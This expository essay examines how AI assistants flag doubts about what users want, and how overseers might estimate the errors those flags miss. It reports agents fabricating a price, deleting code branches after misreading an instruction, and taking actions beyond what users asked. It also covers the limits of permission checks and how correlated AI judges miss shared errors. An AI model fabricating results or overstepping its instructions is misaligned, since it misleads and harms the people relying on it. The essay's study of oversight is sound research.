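Self-report training mainly affects the second of the four rates, the share of doubts that the assistant reports. Suppose the charity's assistant makes 100 errors that the director would never notice, and has some doubt about 30 of them while it works. If it reports 10% of those doubts, the director hears about 3 errors. If training raises that share to 95%, the director hears about 28 or 29, but even perfect reporting couldn't raise the number above 30.

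The form may also raise the first rate, the share of errors that the assistant doubts, by making it look again. Su and Cardie's tests suggest that a direct question brings up more doubts, along with many false alarms. If asked what was ambiguous about the request, the assistant might name the word "promising", even though it had ranked all 400 applications without hesitation. If that happened with another 15 errors, the director would hear about 43 in all. The director would still not hear about the other 55, because the assistant would sincerely report that it had understood the request.

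A confession comes after the work, and Barak and colleagues present it as a way to report misbehavior rather than prevent it. The charity's software would have to request the confession before the director sends the award letters, and show it where the director will see it. A thorough confession about 400 applications could easily run to several pages, and the director has one free afternoon.

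## What do people do with the flags they receive?

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 inferences about what its user wants, and 50 of them are wrong. It flags 60% of the wrong ones, which is 30, and 10% of the right ones, which is 95. The user receives 125 flags, and 24% of them point to an error. If the user reads 30% of the flags with care and answers those correctly, the user catches 9 of the 50 errors.

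Suppose the developers then train the assistant to flag more often, so that it flags 90% of its wrong inferences and 40% of its right ones. Recall rises by half, but the principal now receives 425 flags, and only 45 of them, fewer than 11%, point to an error. If the principal drops to reading 10% of the flags carefully, they will catch between 4 and 5 errors, about half as many as before. To catch 9 again, they would have to read 85 flags carefully, up from about 38.

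The principal in this example does slightly more careful reading than before, about 43 flags instead of 38, and gets less for it. When flags outnumber the careful readings a person will give them, and the person picks which ones to read more or less at random,

errors caught = careful readings × share of flags that point to an error

This formula doesn't include recall. Beyond that limit, the assistant can help only by sending better flags or by making it clear which ones to read. In the tests of planted gaps, the agents identified a gap with between a third and three-quarters of their questions, which is better than 24%, but those tests contained many gaps.

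The argument depends on an invented drop in careful reading, from 30% to 10%. Several studies give some idea of how people's attention works in practice.

### The fiftieth prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran many commands. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a careful reader would have approved them too. To test whether users were reading the prompts, the company hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

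Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Testers who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late figures may include more of them. The testers also worked in a practice environment, and people are probably more careful with their own files. But even early on, before they had seen many prompts, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command.

Anthropic published these figures when announcing that it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It therefore had a reason to make manual approval look bad. More hopefully, the announcement also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands.

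A permission prompt is a poor model of a flag in some respects. The type of command triggers it, whether or not the agent is uncertain, so nearly every prompt is a false alarm and users soon learn to expect that. Users would have more reason to read each flag if an assistant sent one only when it was uncertain.

In other respects flags are harder to deal with than requests to approve a command. Any programmer who read the dangerous command could see what was wrong with it, whereas the charity director would have to think about what "promising" meant. Anthropic could also hand most of the approvals to software, because whether a command will destroy a database hardly depends on who is asking. The software checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Drawing up a shortlist is none of these, and no such check could reveal what the director had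 in mind.

### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, two drugs may interact badly. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of these interaction alerts and write that clinicians' poor acceptance of them, often linked to alert fatigue, limits how well the alerts protect patients. Another review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites a study in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

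Overriding an alert is sometimes the right decision. HealthExec's *Study*, a trade-press report, describes research by Karen Nanji and colleagues on 157,483 alerts of many kinds. Doctors and other prescribers overrode just over half of them, and the researchers classed about half of those overrides as appropriate. Prescribers therefore overrode roughly a quarter of all the alerts when they should have heeded them.

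The review of shared decision support also describes a large medical center where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. On later inspection, 92% were clinically insignificant, so about four of the 48 mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to send 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted the alerts more readily. If all four important alerts survived the cut, they would have been a third of the remaining 12.

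Some direct evidence suggests that receiving many alerts makes people less vigilant. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and more overrides, than nurses who received fewer than ten. According to the review, the study can't establish cause. Busy wards, for instance, may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

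### Fewer prompts and more approvals

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people who received fewer prompts judged each one less well, which suggests that volume is not the whole problem. In this experiment, 113 people with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

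One group approved or refused every action. Another group began by setting standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" 81% of the time. (A third group had a model approve the routine actions for them.)

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, people with rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for those who had to decide on everything. For the lounge pass, the approval rates were 61% and 32%.

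Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts, which left a more permissive group to answer them. That can't explain much of the difference over the lounge pass, since 31 of the 35 people with rules had chosen "ask" for spending. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the matter. Whatever the reason, people's answers to the same question about the same action varied with the setting. A director who has told the assistant "check with me if you're unsure" could become more willing to say yes when it asks.

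For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Otherwise, an assistant that learns from its user's answers could mistake approvals given out of fatigue for confirmation that it had understood.

### Showing people the choices the assistant made

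An assistant can also disclose the choices it made without saying which ones it doubts. These disclosures aren't strictly flags. They avoid the hardest requirement for a flag, which is that the assistant doubt the inference it got wrong, but they give the principal more to read.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the website, finds the price correct and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The teacher's careful checking missed this assumption because none of the agent's steps looked wrong and the teacher didn't know that the price depended on where the children lived.

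Their remedy is to show the paths the agent could have taken but didn't. They tested it on 48 people with some training in statistics, using questions such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Reasonable analyses of the same data gave results ranging from negative to positive. For one question, each participant saw a single analysis, always one of the two extremes. For another, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each.

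The researchers recorded what people believed before and after, and calculated how much weight they gave to what they saw:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief)

Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to an extreme result by about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means adopting it completely. Their final beliefs also tended to be closer to the middle of the range. They took about 138 seconds longer, however, and found the task more demanding. Nine analyses had little advantage over three, though the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

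When asked what they would do next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative analysis. Ten more said vaguely that they would try different models or variables. This nearly measures the detection gap, since most of them couldn't think of the choice that would have changed the result, even though they had relevant training and were explicitly asked.

For the charity, a path map might be three shortlists, one ranked by record, one by need and one by originality. That would probably help the director a lot. But expert analysts supplied the alternatives in the experiment, so the result shows what people can do with a good set of alternatives. If an assistant missed need as a criterion, that shortlist wouldn't be on the map. At 138 extra seconds each, 125 path maps would also add nearly five hours, and 425 would add more than 16.

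In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to fit this reading into time people were already wasting while they waited for an agent. Their program, Sidecar, runs alongside the agent, picks out decisions the user never specified, and suggests other directions. Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or small web tools with and without it. Each wait typically lasted a little over a minute.

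With Sidecar, people said they considered more alternatives that they wouldn't have thought of alone (a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, up from 4). One participant said it pointed out "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". They also reported twice the mental demand, 5 instead of 2.5. They opened 45 of the 112 suggestions, dismissed five, and left most of the others alone. Even a suggestion that missed the point could help. One participant making a restaurant advertisement with dogs rejected some ideas about the dogs' personalities, but got the idea of a closing shot of the restaurant's logo from reading them.

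### When a list of assumptions reassures

A simpler design lists the agent's assumptions next to its answer, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. One task required the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. With the ordinary interface, which displays every step, people and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up, and only three of those six people noticed.

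The researchers then designed an interface that separates what the user required from what the agent assumed. People using it found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the ordinary display were.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a bad sign for notes on finished work, since a tidy list of assumptions can look like proof that somebody has checked everything. In the second of the three studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A director who read "ranked by past record" could accept a wrong ranking for the same reason.

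Path maps may have worked better because they display results. A director who reads "Assumes past record is what matters" has to imagine what would follow from a different assumption, while a second shortlist with 17 different names shows the consequence. However, the two studies measured different things, and neither compared the designs directly.

The extra effort isn't inevitable either. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, gave 14 researchers a tree of the directions an agent had pursued, postponed or ruled out during a long research run. The participants said they understood the agent's decisions better and found the work much less demanding than with a standard chat window and the agent's files. This is probably because a display of choices takes less work to read than hours of transcript, even though it takes more than a single result. These were the participants' own ratings,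 which don't show whether they caught more mistakes.

People respond well to problems they can see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily identified faults that made a check fail, but when the checks passed they often missed the fault and were highly confident anyway. A good flag should make a hidden error more like a failed check. But a failed check shows that something is wrong, while a flag means only that something might be, and it usually appears next to work that looks fine.

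### Can the principal answer?

Even if the director reads the flag and wants to answer it, they may not know the answer, especially if the assistant understands the subject better.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that assistants too often treat people as experts on their own wishes. Someone buying hiking boots can state a price at once. But a person who has never heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain a boot can handle, can't say which depth they want. The researchers divide the features of a product by what a person needs in order to form a preference:

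- For some, such as price, a question is enough.
- For others, the person has to see examples.
- For the rest, the person needs an explanation, as when choosing between two unfamiliar fabrics.

Researchers tested this on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Each person was asked about ten features and could request examples or an explanation instead of answering. Everyone requested help at least once. People then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. That is encouraging, but the researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures don't show that the preferences were sound or would last. People also needed help with different features, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list.

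They also built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who had to learn about their own preferences in this way. Given complete preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it worked with one of these shoppers for five turns, the two chose the right item only 27.6% of the time, and none of the five models tested exceeded 56%. Sometimes the agent's report included the right item, but the shopper didn't recognize it.

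The director may be in this position, able to answer an open question only with a stock phrase about track records. Comparing two applications, one from a well-run group with three other funders and one from a shakier group with none, could reveal the director's real criterion in seconds.

Some flags concern matters that the principal has deliberately left to the assistant. In the Sidecar study, a designer with no programming background was building a sign-up tool for a shared meal. Sidecar correctly pointed out that nobody had decided how the tool's algorithm would choose. She didn't find this useful and wanted suggestions about spacing and fonts, which she could judge. But the way an algorithm chooses can affect things a host cares about, such as whether the last person to sign up gets the dish nobody wanted, and she might well have answered a question about that.

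A less capable principal can therefore answer many technical flags if the assistant translates them into consequences. But the assistant has to know which consequences the principal cares about, and it may be wrong about those too. For example, an assistant that had misunderstood the charity would probably explain the choice between two ranking methods by how reliably each identifies well-run groups.

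### Questions that help to make the answer

If examples help people form a preference, the choice of examples can also shape it. The participants who saw a single extreme analysis moved towards it, and in Yan's experiment the setting alone seems to have changed people's answers. An assistant that illustrates "promising" with three applicants who have excellent records might persuade the director that the charity should look for good records. It could do this unintentionally, because those examples would occur to an assistant that had already read the word that way.

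The fourth condition for closing the detection gap, that the principal answers correctly, assumes that a correct answer exists before the assistant asks. Often one does, and the charity's ten years of awards are good evidence of one. But people also change their minds as they see what is available. In the studies of the web-browsing agent, several participants changed what they wanted after seeing a partial or finished result, such as by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu, although nobody had misunderstood them earlier. When a preference forms during the exchange, an assistant can at least avoid pushing it in one direction.

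A fair question would include examples where the two readings give different results, and wouldn't present the assistant's choice as the default. The director's answer would also deserve more trust if it stayed the same after the assistant presented the strongest case for the other reading. This takes longer than a yes-or-no question, so it makes sense only for a few important doubts.

### How people read "I'm not sure"

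Even a well-chosen flag has to convey how serious the doubt is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. They saw the model's explanation but not the probability it had given its answer. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right, and their judgments distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did.

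The researchers then varied how much doubt the explanations expressed and how long they were. People were less confident when the wording was more doubtful and more confident when the explanation was longer, even if the added length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's actual confidence, people's judgments became better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

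So people notice when an assistant expresses doubt, at least when the doubt comes at the start of the answer, as it did in these explanations. The study used old models, including GPT-3.5, but it is about human readers, who have changed less. The result on length suggests that long explanations can backfire. If the assistant wrote four paragraphs on how it weighed each applicant's record and put a sentence of doubt at the end, the director could come away more confident than with no note at all.

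The improvement also depended on the model's confidence being informative, because the researchers matched the wording to that confidence. An assistant with 97% confidence in the wrong reading would use confident language, and the director would believe it.

### Spending a small budget of attention

People who defend disclosure against the problem of fatigue have several replies, all of which accept that attention is limited and try to spend it better. The usual proposal is to rank flags by what is at stake and whether the principal could undo a mistake later. Ranking by doubt alone can give the wrong order. Take three of the grant assistant's inferences, with invented figures on the scale used earlier, where asking a question costs 1:

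| Inference | Chance it is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to lay out the award letters | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Whether to admit two late applications | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| What "promising" means | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |

The assistant is least doubtful about what "promising" means, but that is the only question worth the director's time. It can estimate the stakes by comparing the shortlists that the readings produce, even without knowing which reading is right. The loss column should account for whether the awards can be reversed. If the charity could still withdraw them next month, the 30 would be much smaller.

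Hospitals have put ranking into practice. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study of one hospital, software sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 0.99%. The 52,146 reminders made up 42% of all the alerts and accounted for about 1% of the prescriptions stopped. The hospital could have dropped nearly all of them without losing much. (The figure for mandatory alerts may reflect how hard they are to get past as much as how carefully doctors read them.)

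Those results also show how much the ranking matters. When the hospital downgraded a type of problem to a reminder, doctors in effect stopped hearing about it. If an assistant had listed its doubt about "promising" under minor points, the disclosure would have had almost no effect. According to the review of nursing vigilance and prescribing, three approaches have each shown promise, but only in studies at single sites: tiered alerts, required explanations for overrides, and software that learns which alerts to suppress.

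Anthropic's automated check is a version of the same idea. It lets safe actions go ahead and interrupts the user mainly over risky ones that Claude can't find a way to avoid. It did far better than people when the company tested it on dangerous commands, but that test doesn't cover doubts about what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing clearly whether an action is reversible, and letting a user refuse a whole approach instead of one action at a time. Both seem sensible, but they come from interviews and a survey, not from a trial. The second would suit the director, who might not object to any single name on the list but still want to reject how the assistant chose them.

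There is less evidence for grouping flags. Two of the 12 people in the first study of the web-browsing agent asked for its questions to come together in one interruption, but this was a request, not a test. One list at lunchtime would disturb the director less than ten separate messages. But some doubts arise only during the work, and it is easier to skim over a list of ten questions than a single one.

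Asking about plans instead of steps has better support. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that approving them hadn't become automatic. It doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully than commands, because plans may be wrong more often, and people may reject a plan because they have thought of something better. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred confirming an agent's work at points along the way to confirming it all at the end, but people can prefer a design that doesn't make them more accurate.

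At the charity, a plan that named the criterion would let the director object before there was an attractive shortlist to give up. But a plan that listed 30 choices would have the same problem as 30 flags.

The remaining option is to explain how the user's answer would change the result. The sweater study tested explanations and found that people could usually state a preference afterwards. The path-map study came closer to what the director needs. It showed people how the result would change, and they relied less on the answer they happened to see. Neither study tested the simplest version, a single line at the top of the shortlist: "If you meant applicants nobody else will fund, 17 of these 20 names would change."

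## How could anyone tell what the flags miss?

The director would see that line only if the assistant had thought of the other reading. If it hadn't, the shortlist would arrive without a flag, just as it would if the assistant had understood the request correctly. The same problem remains over a year of work. Suppose one assistant makes 12 value-inference errors and flags ten of them, while another makes 60 and flags ten. Each user sees ten useful flags and can't tell from them whether the assistant missed two errors or 50.

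### Checking work that nobody questioned

The most direct way to estimate silent errors is to pick unflagged work at random and check it. Take the earlier assistant that made 1,000 inferences, 50 of them wrong, and sent 125 flags that covered 30 of the errors. It leaves 875 unflagged inferences, 20 of which are wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which is about choosing which of a model's answers to review, gives the general relation:

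error rate in unflagged work = overall error rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share of work flagged)

Here that is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.875, or about 2.3%.

Someone who checks 100 of the 875 will find two or three errors on average, but about 9% of the time they will find none. If someone checks n random items and finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so finding none in 100 shows only that the rate is below about 3%. That limit would allow about 25 silent errors among the 875, more than there actually are. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors found.

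An audit of this size can identify a terrible assistant, but it can't distinguish a decent one from a good one, even if it finds a few errors. Two errors in 100 would suggest 17 or 18 among the 875, for a recall of about 63%. But the 95% range for two in 100 is 0.2% to 7%, so recall could be anywhere from 33% to 93%.

It is tempting to check whatever looks doubtful instead, but wrong work often looks fine. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, took 3,019 short answers that a small Apple model had given with high confidence, about 70% of them wrong. They trained a classifier to pick out the wrong ones from 15 features a user could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor who went by appearances would do little better than one who picked at random, and could no longer work out the overall error rate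 from the result. (Audits can still favor high stakes. The charity could check every unflagged inference that moves money and a random few of the rest, as long as it counts the two groups separately.)

The auditor also has to see more than the principal did. A director who rereads the same 20 paragraphs will approve them again, so 100 audits like that would find no errors, and the resulting "below 3%" would be meaningless. The evidence is in the 380 rejected applications. If 17 of the 20 names should have been different, the rejected applications include 17 that the director wanted to fund. Reading 20 of the 380 at random gives about a 61% chance of finding at least one, and reading 40 gives about 86%. At five minutes each, 20 applications take an hour and 40 minutes, a large part of the director's free afternoon. If the reader recognizes only half of the errors they see, finding none in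 100 checks puts the limit at 6% instead of 3%.

An audit can show the charity errors that the assistant never doubted and so could not report. Because the auditor reads real work, these can include kinds of error that nobody had thought of. An audit also helps the charity estimate how likely it is to meet a new kind of error. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates the chance that a user's next encounter with a program reveals an undiscovered defect by dividing the number of defects seen exactly once by the number of encounters. On average, this estimate errs on the high side. If the charity audited 200 jobs and found six kinds of misreading, four of them only once, the chance of a new kind in the next job would be about 4/200, or 2%. This covers only the kinds that the auditor would recognize.

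### Planting requests with a known meaning

Someone at the charity could also write test requests, deciding in advance what each one means, then mix them in with ordinary work and count the flags, much as HiL-Bench does for programming and database tasks. Suppose the deputy writes 50 requests that each depend on a word with two readings. If the assistant misreads 20 and flags eight of those, its recall on the planted requests is 40%. Writing the requests takes the deputy a day or two, and the charity can repeat the test whenever the assistant changes.

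Planted errors can expose failures that ordinary use would hide. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put mistakes into a table of facts that people had copied from published studies, then asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed that the researchers had swapped the contents of two columns, and it cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. Those citations would probably have made a reader who didn't know about the swap trust the table more.

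As with the benchmarks, though, the tester chooses the errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted mistakes in research manuscripts, for example by changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one place but leaving it as 2.25 in the results. A careful reader can find that mistake because the manuscript contradicts itself, but a shortlist of 20 applicants with strong records contains no contradiction that would reveal an error.

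Figures from Anthropic on the automated check in Claude Code give some idea of how much this could matter. The check is meant to stop incidents like one Anthropic had logged, in which the agent deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction. According to a summary on the website gu-log (2026), the check missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. These rates aren't cleanly comparable, because the two sets contain different kinds of action and 17% of 52 is only nine cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* then tested the check on 128 new prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk wasn't. It found a miss rate well above 17%, largely because the check didn't monitor edits to files. Outsiders had thought of cases that the developer's test didn't cover, and there is no reason to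 suppose they thought of them all.

Suppose an assistant flags 90% of its misreadings of the kinds that test writers can imagine and 20% of the others. The planted test will show 90% recall however common each kind is in real use. If half of the assistant's real misreadings are of kinds the test writers can't imagine, its true recall is 55%.

Testing the assistant on old decisions partly solves this problem. The charity could give it the applications from a round that the director judged by hand, hide the awards and ask for the 20 most promising. If the assistant's list shared only three names with the director's and came without a flag, the charity would have found a silent error that nobody had to imagine first. But this works only for jobs the director once did alone, and it treats the old awards as correct. The charity would also run out of rounds to test with, because once the assistant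 does the screening, the results of each new round reflect its judgment as well as the director's.

### Estimating from two lists

The third method uses a second detector, such as another company's model, that looks for errors in the same work. Suppose the assistant finds 30 of its own errors and the second model finds 25, of which 15 are also on the assistant's list. The second model has found half of the assistant's 30. If it is equally good at finding the errors the assistant missed, then its 25 are half of all the errors there are:

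30 × 25 / 15 = 50

Together the two have found 40 different errors, so about ten remain. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals they couldn't see all at once, and software engineers began using it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after an inspection, according to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors succeed and fail independently. The more their blind spots overlap, the further the estimate falls below the true total. Suppose their lists share 20 errors instead of 15. The estimate falls to 30 × 25 / 20, or 37.5. The detectors have now found 35 errors between them, so the charity would conclude that only two or three remain. In fact the total is still 50, and 15 of those errors are on neither list.

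This can happen even if the two models have nothing in common. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are easy to spot and 25 are hard. The assistant finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the second model finds 80% and 20%. They still find 30 and 25 errors. Even if they find errors independently within each group, they will share about 18 easy errors and one or two hard ones, and the estimate will be about 38. Errors in the detection gap are likely to be hard for any detector that relies on the same clues as the principal.

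Software inspectors had the same problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, and correct for them with a factor based on past experience.

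False alarms raise the estimate instead. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out, if one list is complete and correct and the other contains false items, the estimate is too high by a factor of one over the second list's precision. The 125 flags in the earlier example had a precision of 24%, if precision counts only real errors, so comparing them, unchecked, with a perfect list of the 50 errors would give an estimate of 208. A person therefore still has to confirm what both models report before anyone can calculate the estimate, even though a second model can go through 400 applications for very little money.

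Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the method to AI agents, using the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate the total number of actions they had taken. The 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable test runs when the activity logs were compared with a record of the state the agents left behind. With the activity logs alone, it did so in only ten. In simulations where the logs were somewhat more likely to miss actions that the final record also couldn't show, the range contained the true number as little as 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so a reader couldn't have told from the output that the estimate had become unreliable.

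### How far models err together

Long before language models, engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 versions of a program written separately from one specification and ran a million tests on them. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

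Language models have much more in common than those programmers did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced a match about a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

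Two accurate models agree a lot simply because both are usually right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far agreement exceeds that level:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and 1 means they always agree. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and these models are now old, but newer results are consistent with theirs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label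 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected from independent judges. By a standard formula, the nine opinions were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Choosing a second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then they both accept the same false claim at the rate

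p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, they are both wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time when their errors overlap completely. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from how often each model is wrong, so choosing a more accurate second model may help more than choosing a less similar one. Overall, disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors.

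A second model that exposes two-fifths of the errors is still useful to the director, even when nobody can trust the estimate of how many remain. If its answer was to rank by need, the director would learn about the other reading at once.

A person would probably make a better second detector. In Kohli's study, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the measure that gave the models 2.0 to 2.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These tasks all have known answers, and misreadings of what a user wants might overlap more or less than errors on such tasks do. But any model that learned English from a great deal of text would naturally read "promising" as "strong record", while the deputy who knows the regular applicants has learned what the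 charity means by it.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a task close to the charity's, in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit for the job. But if one model ranks a good applicant too low, the next may do the same.

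### Errors that all three would miss

Some errors are rare. If the assistant makes a certain serious mistake once a year, an audit of 100 unflagged inferences out of 875 has an 11% chance of including it. A planted test will catch it only if somebody thought to plant that kind of mistake, and a single error barely affects an estimate from two lists.

Other errors go unnoticed because every checker interprets the request as the assistant does. The second model takes "promising" to mean a strong record, and so does whoever writes the test requests. Even the director may have started to judge applicants that way after approving the assistant's shortlists for five years.

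Gorbett and colleagues offer one check that needs no answer key. If both models accept both a claim and its opposite, they share at least one error, whichever claim is true. But models whose misreading of a request is internally consistent will pass, because they will agree that the director wants strong records and deny that the director wants anything else. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone can't distinguish such models from two that are both right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that the scores and disagreements of a panel of AI judges can't reveal an error all the judges share without further assumptions or an outside reference.

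The charity's files may contain no evidence of a mistake in its shortlist. If the application form has no question about other funders, an auditor could read all 380 rejected applications and find nothing wrong. To check, the charity would have to telephone some of the rejected applicants a year later and ask whether their projects had gone ahead.
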